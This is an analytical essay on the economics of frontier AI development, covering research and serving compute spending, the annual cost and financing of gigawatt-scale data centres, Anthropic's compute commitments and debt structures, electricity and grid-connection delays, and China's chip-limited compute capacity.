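| Company and period | Research compute | Serving customers | Research as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
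| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's serving figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. The Anthropic figures come from the news site The Information, which reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training that year, with revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. Epoch AI took the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, to be the cost of serving customers. It calls these estimates somewhat speculative.

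Anthropic's later filing allows a rough check of the $6.8 billion total. EconoTimes reports that compute and infrastructure cost $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned about 69 cents per dollar spent on compute in the fourth quarter of 2025. With revenue of about $2.1 billion, this implies a compute bill of about $3 billion for that quarter. If third-quarter spending was between that of the second and fourth quarters, the year's total was between $6.7 billion and $8.3 billion. The $6.8 billion total from press figures is near the low end of this range.

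The same expense rose from $433 million in 2023 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the company's accounts. Epoch AI calculates that it is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The recent totals can't be taken as the cost of training, because the number of paying customers grew even faster. In *AI*, a commentary on the filing, Parekh (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

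Higher prices also accounted for part of the increase. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the unaudited third-quarter accounts that Anthropic added to its prospectus on November 2. The company bought $5 billion of that quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

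The 2025 proportions can't be applied to 2026 either. If serving customers still cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue, it would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter, more than the entire compute bill. If research still took 60% of compute, as in the same 2025 estimate, it would have cost nearly $6 billion. Serving must have become cheaper relative to revenue, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much, so research's share of compute could have risen or fallen.

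Denain and Wu had hoped that the share sales of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX would provide better data. So far, Anthropic's has provided a reliable total but apparently no split between training and serving compute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, covers the November 2 amendment and reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion without that split. Tully explains that Anthropic's own measure of "compute efficiency" compares revenue with the whole compute expense. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, object that the company also doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually, which makes it harder to tell higher prices from greater use. Anthropic has since revised the prospectus in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a later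 version could still add the split.

### Whether experiments keep newcomers out

If followers can skip most of the exploring, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than the leader does. Denain and Wu tested this prediction with OpenAI, which was at the frontier, and MiniMax and Z.ai, which were behind it. MiniMax fits the prediction, and it may have had help from distillation, since Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share would also be close to OpenAI's without the uncertain video model. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems right.

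The absolute sums are more informative than the shares. Excluding final runs, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute in a year, Z.ai about $190 million and MiniMax about $110 million. At $2 per chip-hour, OpenAI's whole research budget would have rented about 285,000 H100s around the clock, compared with about 12,000 for Z.ai and 8,000 for MiniMax. A company can therefore develop and publish models with a far smaller budget for experiments than a leader's. But Z.ai and MiniMax still spent several times more on other research than on final runs, so a newcomer who budgeted only for the final run would run out of money long before reaching it.

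Some of this spending may be optional. A company that has reserved chips for a large run will use them for experiments during the rest of the year, and a company with more chips will try more ideas. The accounts show how much each company spent on exploring, but not how much of that it needed to spend to get the same model. They also can't show how much a follower saved by learning from others, because that would require knowing what its model would have cost without that help.

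Figures from three companies show that OpenAI's low share for final runs in 2024 was not unique, but the sample is too small to explain why the shares differ, and it gives no trend over time. OpenAI, the only frontier company of the three, has also greatly increased its spending since. Epoch AI reports that it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times its total for research and serving in 2024. Even if final runs took a much larger share of that budget than in 2024, a challenger trying to discover the next improvement first would probably still need billions of dollars for experiments. A challenger content to follow the leaders would need far less, as long as their methods keep leaking out.

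## Chips, data centres and the money to pay for them

A developer's spending on research compute helps pay for machines that somebody had to buy in advance. The largest data centres now cost more than even leading developers can pay out of revenue, so building them depends on outside money. A newcomer must therefore be able to afford the machines and also find a lender willing to accept them as collateral.

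### The annual cost of a one-gigawatt data centre

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and about $8.5 billion a year. The annual figure combines a yearly share of the $38 billion with $0.9 billion in running costs, which cover maintenance, staff, taxes, water and electricity. Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of the running costs on the model's inputs. Servers alone make up 60% of the annual total. The model, published in May 2026, assumes that a large American cloud company owns the site, fills it with Nvidia's GB200 servers and takes its power from the grid.

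To find the yearly share, Epoch AI multiplies the purchase price by a capital recovery factor:

capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>)

Here n is the life of the equipment in years and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors expect. The factor is the equal yearly payment that repays one dollar over n years with that return. A payment due in t years is worth today its amount divided by (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>. Payments of one dollar a year for n years are therefore worth (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>) ÷ r today, and the factor is one divided by that sum. Equipment that lasts five years would cost 20 cents a year per dollar of price if investors wanted no return, and it costs 25 cents at a discount rate of 8%.

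Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building, which lasts longer. Its totals roughly fit a split of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for everything else. Groww's investor newsletter, *Everything that is built around the chips*, puts the building and its supporting systems at a similar $11.3 million per megawatt. The table assumes this split and a discount rate of 8%, both chosen to fit the published totals.

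| Life of servers and networking | Recovery factor | Servers and networking | Everything else, with running costs | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.388 | $10.09 billion | $2.46 billion | $12.55 billion |
| About 5 years (Epoch AI's factor) | 0.24 | $6.24 billion | $2.46 billion | $8.70 billion |
| 7 years | 0.192 | $4.99 billion | $2.46 billion | $7.45 billion |

The top and bottom rows round to the $13 billion and $7 billion that Epoch AI gives for lives of three and seven years. Compared with a five-year life, losing two years adds nearly $4 billion to the annual cost, while gaining two saves little more than $1 billion. An owner who expects five years and gets three is in serious trouble. This can happen even if the old chips still work, because newer ones can make them too slow to be worth their electricity and space.

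Other estimates for a gigawatt run from about $30 billion to $60 billion, partly because people measure the gigawatt differently and assume different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the frontier data centers hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole facility, since part of the facility's power goes to cooling and other overheads. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the brokerage Bernstein put a gigawatt of GB200 capacity at $35 billion. Nvidia's figure was $50 billion to $60 billion, and Bernstein thought Nvidia was looking ahead to more expensive chips.

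Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips have now arrived. Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. With Epoch AI's recovery factors, that would be about $11 billion a year, although the site would also do more computing than one with older chips.

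### From a data centre to a chip-hour

The cost of a chip-hour is the annual cost divided by the number of chips, then by the 8,760 hours in a year. A GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and uses about 120 kilowatts, according to Groww. If the racks used all the power, a gigawatt would run 8,333 of them, or 600,000 chips. The real number must be lower because other equipment in the halls also needs power. Bernstein's estimate of $5.9 million per rack, including a share of the building, implies about 5,900 racks and 427,000 chips.

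At $8.5 billion a year, a chip-hour costs the owner between $1.62 and $2.27. If the equipment lasts only three years, the cost rises to between $2.47 and $3.48.

These figures spread the cost over every hour of the year, including hours when a chip is idle. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average. If idle time accounted for the entire 29% shortfall, an hour of actual use would cost $2.28 to $3.20. The true cost is probably between the two ranges, since a working chip often draws less than its maximum power.

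A GB200 chip has about 2.5 times the 16-bit peak speed of an H100, so an H100 at the $2 an hour used in earlier sections provides much less computing for the money. The run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that would take 401 million chip-hours on H100s would take about 160 million on GB200s at the same utilization. That would cost the owner $260 million to $360 million, compared with $800 million for rented H100s. If the whole site could work on it at once, the run would last 11 to 16 days.

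The owner of a modern gigawatt site could repeat the largest known training run in about two weeks, for about 3% to 4% of the site's annual cost. The obstacle for a newcomer is that nobody builds such a site for two weeks of work, so someone has to commit to paying for it for the rest of its operating life.

### The chip seller's margin and the queue for supply

Much of the money spent on servers is profit for the company that designs the chips. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, with a gross margin of 74.8%. Of every $100 in sales, about $25 covered the cost of making the products, $8 covered research and other operating expenses, and the remaining $67 was operating profit. These figures are for the whole company, but data centres brought in 93% of the revenue.

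Suppose $20 billion of the $26 billion for computing equipment in the example goes to Nvidia. Making those products would cost Nvidia about $5 billion. At a gross margin of 50%, which would still be healthy for most manufacturers, Nvidia would charge $10 billion. The site would then cost $10 billion less up front and about $2.4 billion less a year, which is more than any efficiency in the building or its staff could save.

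A developer can avoid part of this margin by using other chips. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company wrote its own software to decide which work runs on which chips, which took "years of significant investment". A newcomer without such software has less room to bargain. It would still pay a margin on TPUs, because Google and its chip partner Broadcom don't supply them at cost.

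Nvidia's margin may have peaked for now. The company expects a margin of 71% to 72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The decline may not help buyers, because it comes from higher costs. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that these costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next financial year.

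Chip supply is also a constraint. Memory has replaced advanced packaging as the scarcest input, and chip designers protect themselves against shortages by committing to buy parts far in advance. Secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. At that quarter's production costs of about $29 billion, the commitments would cover more than three years, though Nvidia is growing fast enough to use them up sooner.

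The $390 billion total does not show how much is for packaging, memory or wafers. But a smaller chip designer that can't make such promises has to take the supply that is left, and so do developers who want its chips. Nvidia's own sales extend well beyond the largest cloud companies, which accounted for $60.1 billion of its data-centre revenue. Specialized AI clouds, industry and other businesses accounted for $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. A developer that can't get chips from Amazon or Google has more places to rent them than it did in 2025.

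### Renting, reserving and owning

Renting costs more per hour than owning, but the owner bears the risk that the chips will lose value. Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* attributes to the chip analyst Dylan Patel a rent of $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt in August 2026, including chips and building. This second-hand figure counts all the power the site takes from the grid. With Epoch AI's allowance of 14% for cooling and other overheads, the rent is $11.4 million to $17.1 million per megawatt of computing equipment, compared with an owner's cost of $8.5 million in Epoch AI's model.

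Owning is therefore cheaper than renting only if the machines are useful for at least half to three-quarters of the time, assuming that a tenant could pay this rent for just the hours it needs. If the equipment lasts three years instead of five, the owner's cost rises to $13 million per megawatt. Owning then costs more than renting at the low end of the range, even if the machines run constantly.

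Few developers can rent compute at short notice on the scale of a frontier company, and those that do pay a premium. The extra cost of short-term compute pushed Anthropic into an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan connects this to the company's effort to lock in long-term capacity, much of it through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic expects this capacity to be cheaper than what it now rents at short notice.

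A reservation is cheaper because the tenant takes on some of the owner's risk. Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to reserve capacity from three cloud companies: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the suppliers deliver (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). It can end the contracts if a supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it (AIStockWire, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, 2026), but not because demand for Claude falls.

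Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that most of them can cut their use with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its capacity around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it could still pay if demand disappointed. A newcomer has no customers on which to base even a pessimistic forecast, so its promise to pay for five years is worth much less to a supplier.

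### How Anthropic financed machines it could not buy

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, mostly for chips and the rest for buildings. Other companies borrowed this money, and Anthropic promised to pay rent.

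Anthropic agreed to lease more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years from AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction. Investors led by funds under the management firm Apollo committed to lend that company $34.5 billion. It buys the systems with the loans, which it repays from Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the machines. They release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the company never borrows much for equipment that has not yet been delivered.

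Repaying the whole $34.5 billion in equal yearly payments over five years, at an average interest rate of 6%, would cost $8.2 billion a year. That is nearly all the revenue Anthropic was earning when it announced the plan. The lenders were relying on Anthropic to grow, and they wanted protection in case it didn't.

Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, provided most of that protection by promising to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders fall into three groups, or tranches.

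| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backing | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

For example, if Anthropic defaulted when the company that owns the racks still owed $20 billion to the A lenders and $3 billion to the B lenders, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the racks sold for $12 billion, the A lenders would get all of it and Broadcom would pay them the missing $8 billion. The B lenders would lose their $3 billion. Broadcom's total exposure is reportedly capped at $29 billion.

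The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do, which saves up to $660 million a year on $24 billion. The gap reflects both Broadcom's backing and the A2 lenders' right to be repaid first, which would be valuable even without Broadcom. If the racks in the example sold for $21 billion, the A lenders would recover their full $20 billion, while the B lenders would recover only a third of their loan. The 2.75 points are therefore an upper bound on what the backing alone is worth to a lender.

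This upper bound applies only to the interest rate, not to the amount Anthropic could have raised without Broadcom. Lenders who would risk $4.5 billion at 8.5% might not have risked $34.5 billion at a similar rate. If the whole debt carried 8.5%, the yearly payments in the calculation above would rise only from $8.2 billion to $8.8 billion. Broadcom's backing therefore probably mattered more for persuading enough lenders to take part than for lowering the rate.

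A similar arrangement between different companies covers the buildings. Developers at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres and lease them to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies the capacity to Anthropic.

| Site | Developer | Power for computing | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.200 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733 billion | $8.4 million |
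| Abernathy | Joint venture with Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.300 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.250 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.700 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.183 billion | $10.6 million |

The average of $10.6 million per megawatt is close to the cost of a building without its computers in the one-gigawatt example, which suggests that lenders paid for most of the construction.

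Google supports these projects in case Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner it can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return it received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. Its support begins only when the lease does, so until then the lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. Even with Google's support, they charge 7.75%, two percentage points more than the main tranche of the chip debt. Epoch AI thinks that possible construction delays and the limits on Google's promise explain part of the higher rate. The developers contributed sites that already had permits and large power connections, which money alone would not have bought quickly.

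Broadcom has also offered Anthropic credit more directly, by separately agreeing to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash for chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Each quarter's interest is added to the debt, so $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion. Forlini counts another $20 billion of potential financing from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Some of this depends on how many chips arrive and how much revenue Anthropic earns.

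### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10, 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

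Readers of the news in October and November could find totals from about $540 billion upwards, all from versions of the same prospectus.

| Version | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 26 | $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts in 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| October 26 | Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases | Kahn |
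| October 26 | About $800 billion | Contracts by supplier, including $161 billion of TPU leases through Broadcom | Parekh |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that have not started | Rijo |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same categories, updated | EconoTimes |

Most of the range comes from differences in what people counted, especially whether they included chip leases. New contracts account for a small part of it. For example, the commitment to Google's cloud rose by nearly $7 billion between the first two versions.

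The larger totals don't include everything in the smaller ones. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the $895.4 billion leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements without a fixed price. The estimate in Forlini's lower total appears to be an earlier version of this figure. The $895.4 billion also includes $213.8 billion that Anthropic could still cancel or that depends on unmet conditions. Excluding that amount would reduce the total to about $682 billion, while keeping it and adding the unpriced arrangements would raise the total to more than $1 trillion.

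Anthropic's payments due by late 2027 look manageable. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, and has since sold shares. Its ability to make the later payments depends on revenue growth. After the first twelve months, about $381 billion falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $117 billion a year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $68 billion a year, which also has to cover staff and other bills.

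### Whether the money will last, and who can get it

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Lenders had put up nearly $50 billion for a company with little revenue, and Anthropic and OpenAI were earning far more by then. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, another investment firm, describe the chip financing as the first deal in a programme for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. More lenders should join if early borrowers pay on time.

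Stock market conditions have since become much less favourable. 24/7 Wall St. reported that chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, and Xinhua described another AI sell-off on December 4. Oracle, which has a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI, told investors in late October that $20 billion would cover the rest of its building plans until 2030. Five days later it filed to raise all of it at once, half in bonds and half in new shares, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026). Oracle may have doubted that it could raise money as cheaply next year.

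Yet Anthropic raised more than $81.3 billion in November, in the middle of all this. That was a record for a first share sale, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Investors had placed about $500 billion of orders, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO as Nvidia scandal rattles AI stocks* (2026). Anthropic already had the money when its shares fell 8.5% on their first full day of trading, a fall reported in Almazora's *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (2026).

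For the leading developers, Epoch AI's view has held up so far, but it looks less secure than it did in August because the protections in these deals could all fail at the same time. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic would struggle to pay its rent just as the racks lost their resale value, and Broadcom would have to cover larger losses while its own sales were falling. The interest rate on the next large loan without a supplier's backing would be a better guide to this danger than share prices.

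An unknown entrant would find it much harder to get the same terms. In late 2025 Anthropic was small compared with its plans, but it had billions of dollars in revenue and a widely used product. Even so, lenders took only 13% of the chip debt without Broadcom's support. Broadcom could expect a growing customer in return for that support, whereas with an unproven developer it would be risking its own money on a tenant that might never sell anything.

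Smaller sums are more realistic. The hypothetical developer in the first section needed 25,000 accelerators costing $1.5 billion. On terms like those of the A2 tranche, 5.75% over five years, it would pay about $354 million a year. A lender with no supplier behind it might ask for 15% and repayment within three years, or $657 million a year. That is expensive, but investors have put more than that into young AI companies. The lender could also hope to resell the chips for a good price while they are scarce.

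Suppliers also have reasons to help some newcomers. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, $150 billion more than its supply commitments alone, so Nvidia is presumably supporting some of the companies that buy its chips. Google supported Fluidstack, a far less well-known company, because Fluidstack's data centres would hold Google's chips and Anthropic would use them. An entrant that offered a chip seller a similar benefit could perhaps finance its first cluster this way. To finance a gigawatt of capacity, it would probably first need customers of its own or a rich parent company.

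## Electricity as a cost and as a limit on building

Electricity is one of the smaller costs of training a frontier model, but a developer that has the chips still needs a site with enough power to run them. Connecting a new site to the grid can take longer than constructing the data center, and waiting a year for power can cost far more than the power itself.

### The electricity bill for one gigawatt

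With the 71% average use and 14% allowance for cooling and other overheads in Epoch AI's one-gigawatt model, a year's consumption is

1,000,000 kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.09 billion kilowatt-hours

At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $591 million, or 7% of the site's annual cost of $8.5 billion. That price is an average for American industrial customers in 2024, weighted towards the states with the most data-centre projects.

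| Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity per year | Total cost per year | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.17 cents (half) | $0.30 billion | $8.2 billion | −3% |
| 8.34 cents | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | |
| 16.68 cents (double) | $1.18 billion | $9.1 billion | +7% |
| 25.02 cents (triple) | $1.77 billion | $9.7 billion | +14% |

Electricity accounts for only 11 to 16 cents of the $1.62 to $2.27 that each chip-hour costs the owner. Its price would have to reach about 63 cents per kilowatt-hour to raise the owner's costs as much as having chips that last three years instead of five. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about $26 million at 8.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Older estimates put energy at 2% to 6% of a model's development cost.

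### Why a site can wait years for power

The owner pays for average use, but the grid connection has to cover the peak. At full load, a site draws about 1.4 times the power its computing equipment uses, according to Epoch AI's average of two industry figures. A site with a gigawatt of equipment that uses 0.81 gigawatts on average, including cooling, could therefore need a 1.4-gigawatt connection. The utility needs enough power stations and transmission lines to supply that much, and someone has to build a substation with transformers to lower the voltage.

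Data centres can be built faster than the grid can be expanded to supply them. *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), from the American think tank IFP, quotes an energy consultant who said that construction takes one to two years and the wait for power is "three years to none". New power stations had to queue for permission to connect, and utilities were building few transmission lines. *Powering Intelligence* (2024), from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, estimated that connecting a data centre takes one to two years, while the wider grid investments take five to ten years or more.

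Those waits predate most of the gigawatt sites. Satellite records from 2025 and 2026 show how much building times vary. Epoch AI measures each site's computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would give the same performance. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, had nothing running in February 2025 and 280,000 H100 equivalents by October. Meta's Hyperion site first appears in the records in December 2024 and was still not operating in April 2026. Epoch AI projects that it will have 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028. The dates show that some companies can get a large site running within a year, but not how much of either period the builders spent waiting for power.

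Generating power on site can shorten the wait. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, describes how xAI, now part of SpaceX, did this at the first Colossus site in Memphis. By August 2025 the company had doubled the site to 200,000 chips. It expected to draw 300 megawatts from the grid that autumn and used gas generators in the meantime. A TechCrunch report that EPRI cites describes a lawsuit against xAI for running more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines without permits. Turbines are also hard to get. Latitude Media, an energy news site, reported that demand from data centres was causing a backlog of orders.

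Utilities are also cautious, because a substation or transmission line can outlast the data centre it serves. If the data centre closes early, the utility has to recover the cost from somebody else. IFP describes an Ohio utility's proposal to make data centres pay for 90% of the electricity they request, whether or not they use it. For a request of 1.4 gigawatts at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, this would raise the annual bill from $591 million to about $920 million. The increase is only 4% of the site's annual cost. For a newcomer, it would probably be less of an obstacle than having to convince the utility, as well as its own lenders, that it will still be in business in ten years.

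### What a year's delay costs

Suppose the chips for a one-gigawatt site arrive on time and the power comes a year late. On the split used in the previous section, the owner has $26 billion of servers and networking and $12 billion of buildings and other equipment standing idle. With Epoch AI's recovery factors, the lost year costs

$26 billion × 0.24 + $12 billion × 0.13 ≈ $7.8 billion

That would pay for 13 years of electricity. The lost year costs $11.7 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $6.6 billion if it lasts seven.

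Temporary power is worth a great deal to an owner in this position. The $7.8 billion cost of waiting a year comes to $1.10 for each of the 7.09 billion kilowatt-hours the site would use in that time. Running on generators for the year would be better than waiting even if their electricity cost ten times the normal price. Epoch AI expects on-site generation to also make the facility more expensive to build, but the added cost would have to be enormous to make waiting the better choice.

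A careful owner would delay the chips until the power was ready, if the supplier allowed it. Only the buildings would then stand idle, at a cost of about $1.6 billion for the year, and the owner could buy newer chips. At the recent rate of improvement, these would provide about 1.5 times as much computing for the same money. But the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase per year. A site planned to match the largest data centre but opened a year late would have less than half the capacity of the largest one at that time, even with the newer chips.

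### How much power a single training run needs

*Scaling Intelligence* puts the largest training runs of 2025 at 100 to 150 megawatts each, compared with 22 megawatts for GPT-4. It projects 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The forecast combines three growth rates:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

Training compute has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. EPRI and Epoch AI expected chips to do 33% to 52% more arithmetic per unit of energy each year, where the higher figure allows for a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. They also expected training runs to get 10% to 20% longer each year, which lowers the power needed at any one time by spreading the work over more days. At the midpoints of these estimates, the power needed grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6 times a year. The full range is 2.2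 to 2.9 times.

Training runs had been getting longer by 25% to 50% a year. EPRI and Epoch AI expected this growth to slow because runs already lasted more than 100 days and developers were in a hurry to release models. They acknowledged that developers might respond to the slowdown by training with less compute instead of using more power, which would make their power forecast too high.

The forecast implies that the largest training run's power draw will grow from about 100 megawatts in early 2025 to roughly 0.4–0.7 gigawatts in late 2026. At least one operating site, Colossus 2, can supply that. It has the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100s, or about 440,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 2.5 H100s each. A Blackwell chip draws about 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 2.44 to include its share of the server, network, cooling and losses. A site with that many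 chips would therefore draw roughly 1.1 gigawatts at its peak.

This shows that the forecast was physically possible, but not that anyone has trained a model at that scale. EPRI points out that a training run may not use its whole site, and that companies may build larger sites than they need to keep their options open. Colossus 2 has several users, including Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so a single run is unlikely to use the whole site.

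Another plan from the 2025 paper appears to be roughly on schedule. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 1.2 gigawatts of power and 400,000 Blackwell chips by 2026, equivalent to about a million H100s. Epoch AI found half of that capacity in place in May 2026 and projected the rest for November. The projections for 2030 are much less certain. In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI warns that the forecast doesn't model the limits on supplying so much power. A 16-gigawatt run would need more than 1% of US generating capacity.

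Developers can avoid some of those limits by splitting a training run across several sites. Each site works on part of the training data, and the sites regularly combine their results so that they all continue with the same parameters. Google trained its Gemini 1.5 models in data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and has reportedly built clusters whose sites are 15 to 50 miles apart. Dividing a gigawatt of equipment equally among four sites would reduce the largest connection needed from 1.4 gigawatts to 350 megawatts.

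Splitting a training run across several sites would not change the total electricity or number of chips it needs. Sites 50 miles apart can avoid an overloaded substation, but they may still depend on the same regional grid. Using sites in different regions requires more fibre-optic cable, and the longer delays between sites make training less efficient. Splitting is most useful to a company that can find several medium-sized sites but no large one, provided it has engineers who can make the links work.

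### Plentiful power and too few chips in China

China is a test of how much AI developers can build with abundant electricity but too few chips. American export controls limit their access to the best accelerators and to the equipment for making them. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of the country's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

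Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on four buildings and estimated that the units could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the computing equipment in the three operating buildings at 170 megawatts. From Huawei's chip sales, Cottier and Bye estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Each 910C does about 76% of the work of an H100. Together, the site's chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

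The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so Horinger could have between 3% and 13% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Horinger gets about 480 H100 equivalents from each megawatt of computing equipment, less than half what a site with Nvidia's GB200 systems would get. Huawei could make up for this with more electricity if it had the chips. To match Colossus 2, it would need about 2.3 gigawatts and 1.4 million 910Cs, but it had sold only 907,000 in total by the end of March 2026. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing capacity as Huawei.

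China's cheaper electricity doesn't make up for getting less computing for the same money. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that three years of electricity for a 400-megawatt site costs about $350 million in China and just under $600 million in the United States. Its stated prices of 6 and 9 cents per kilowatt-hour give a smaller gap of about $190 million. Either saving is small compared with the $5.6 billion it estimates for the American site's hardware. According to Epoch AI, Horinger cost about $38 million per megawatt to build and equip, the same as the American site in Epoch AI's cost model, but provided less than half the computing.

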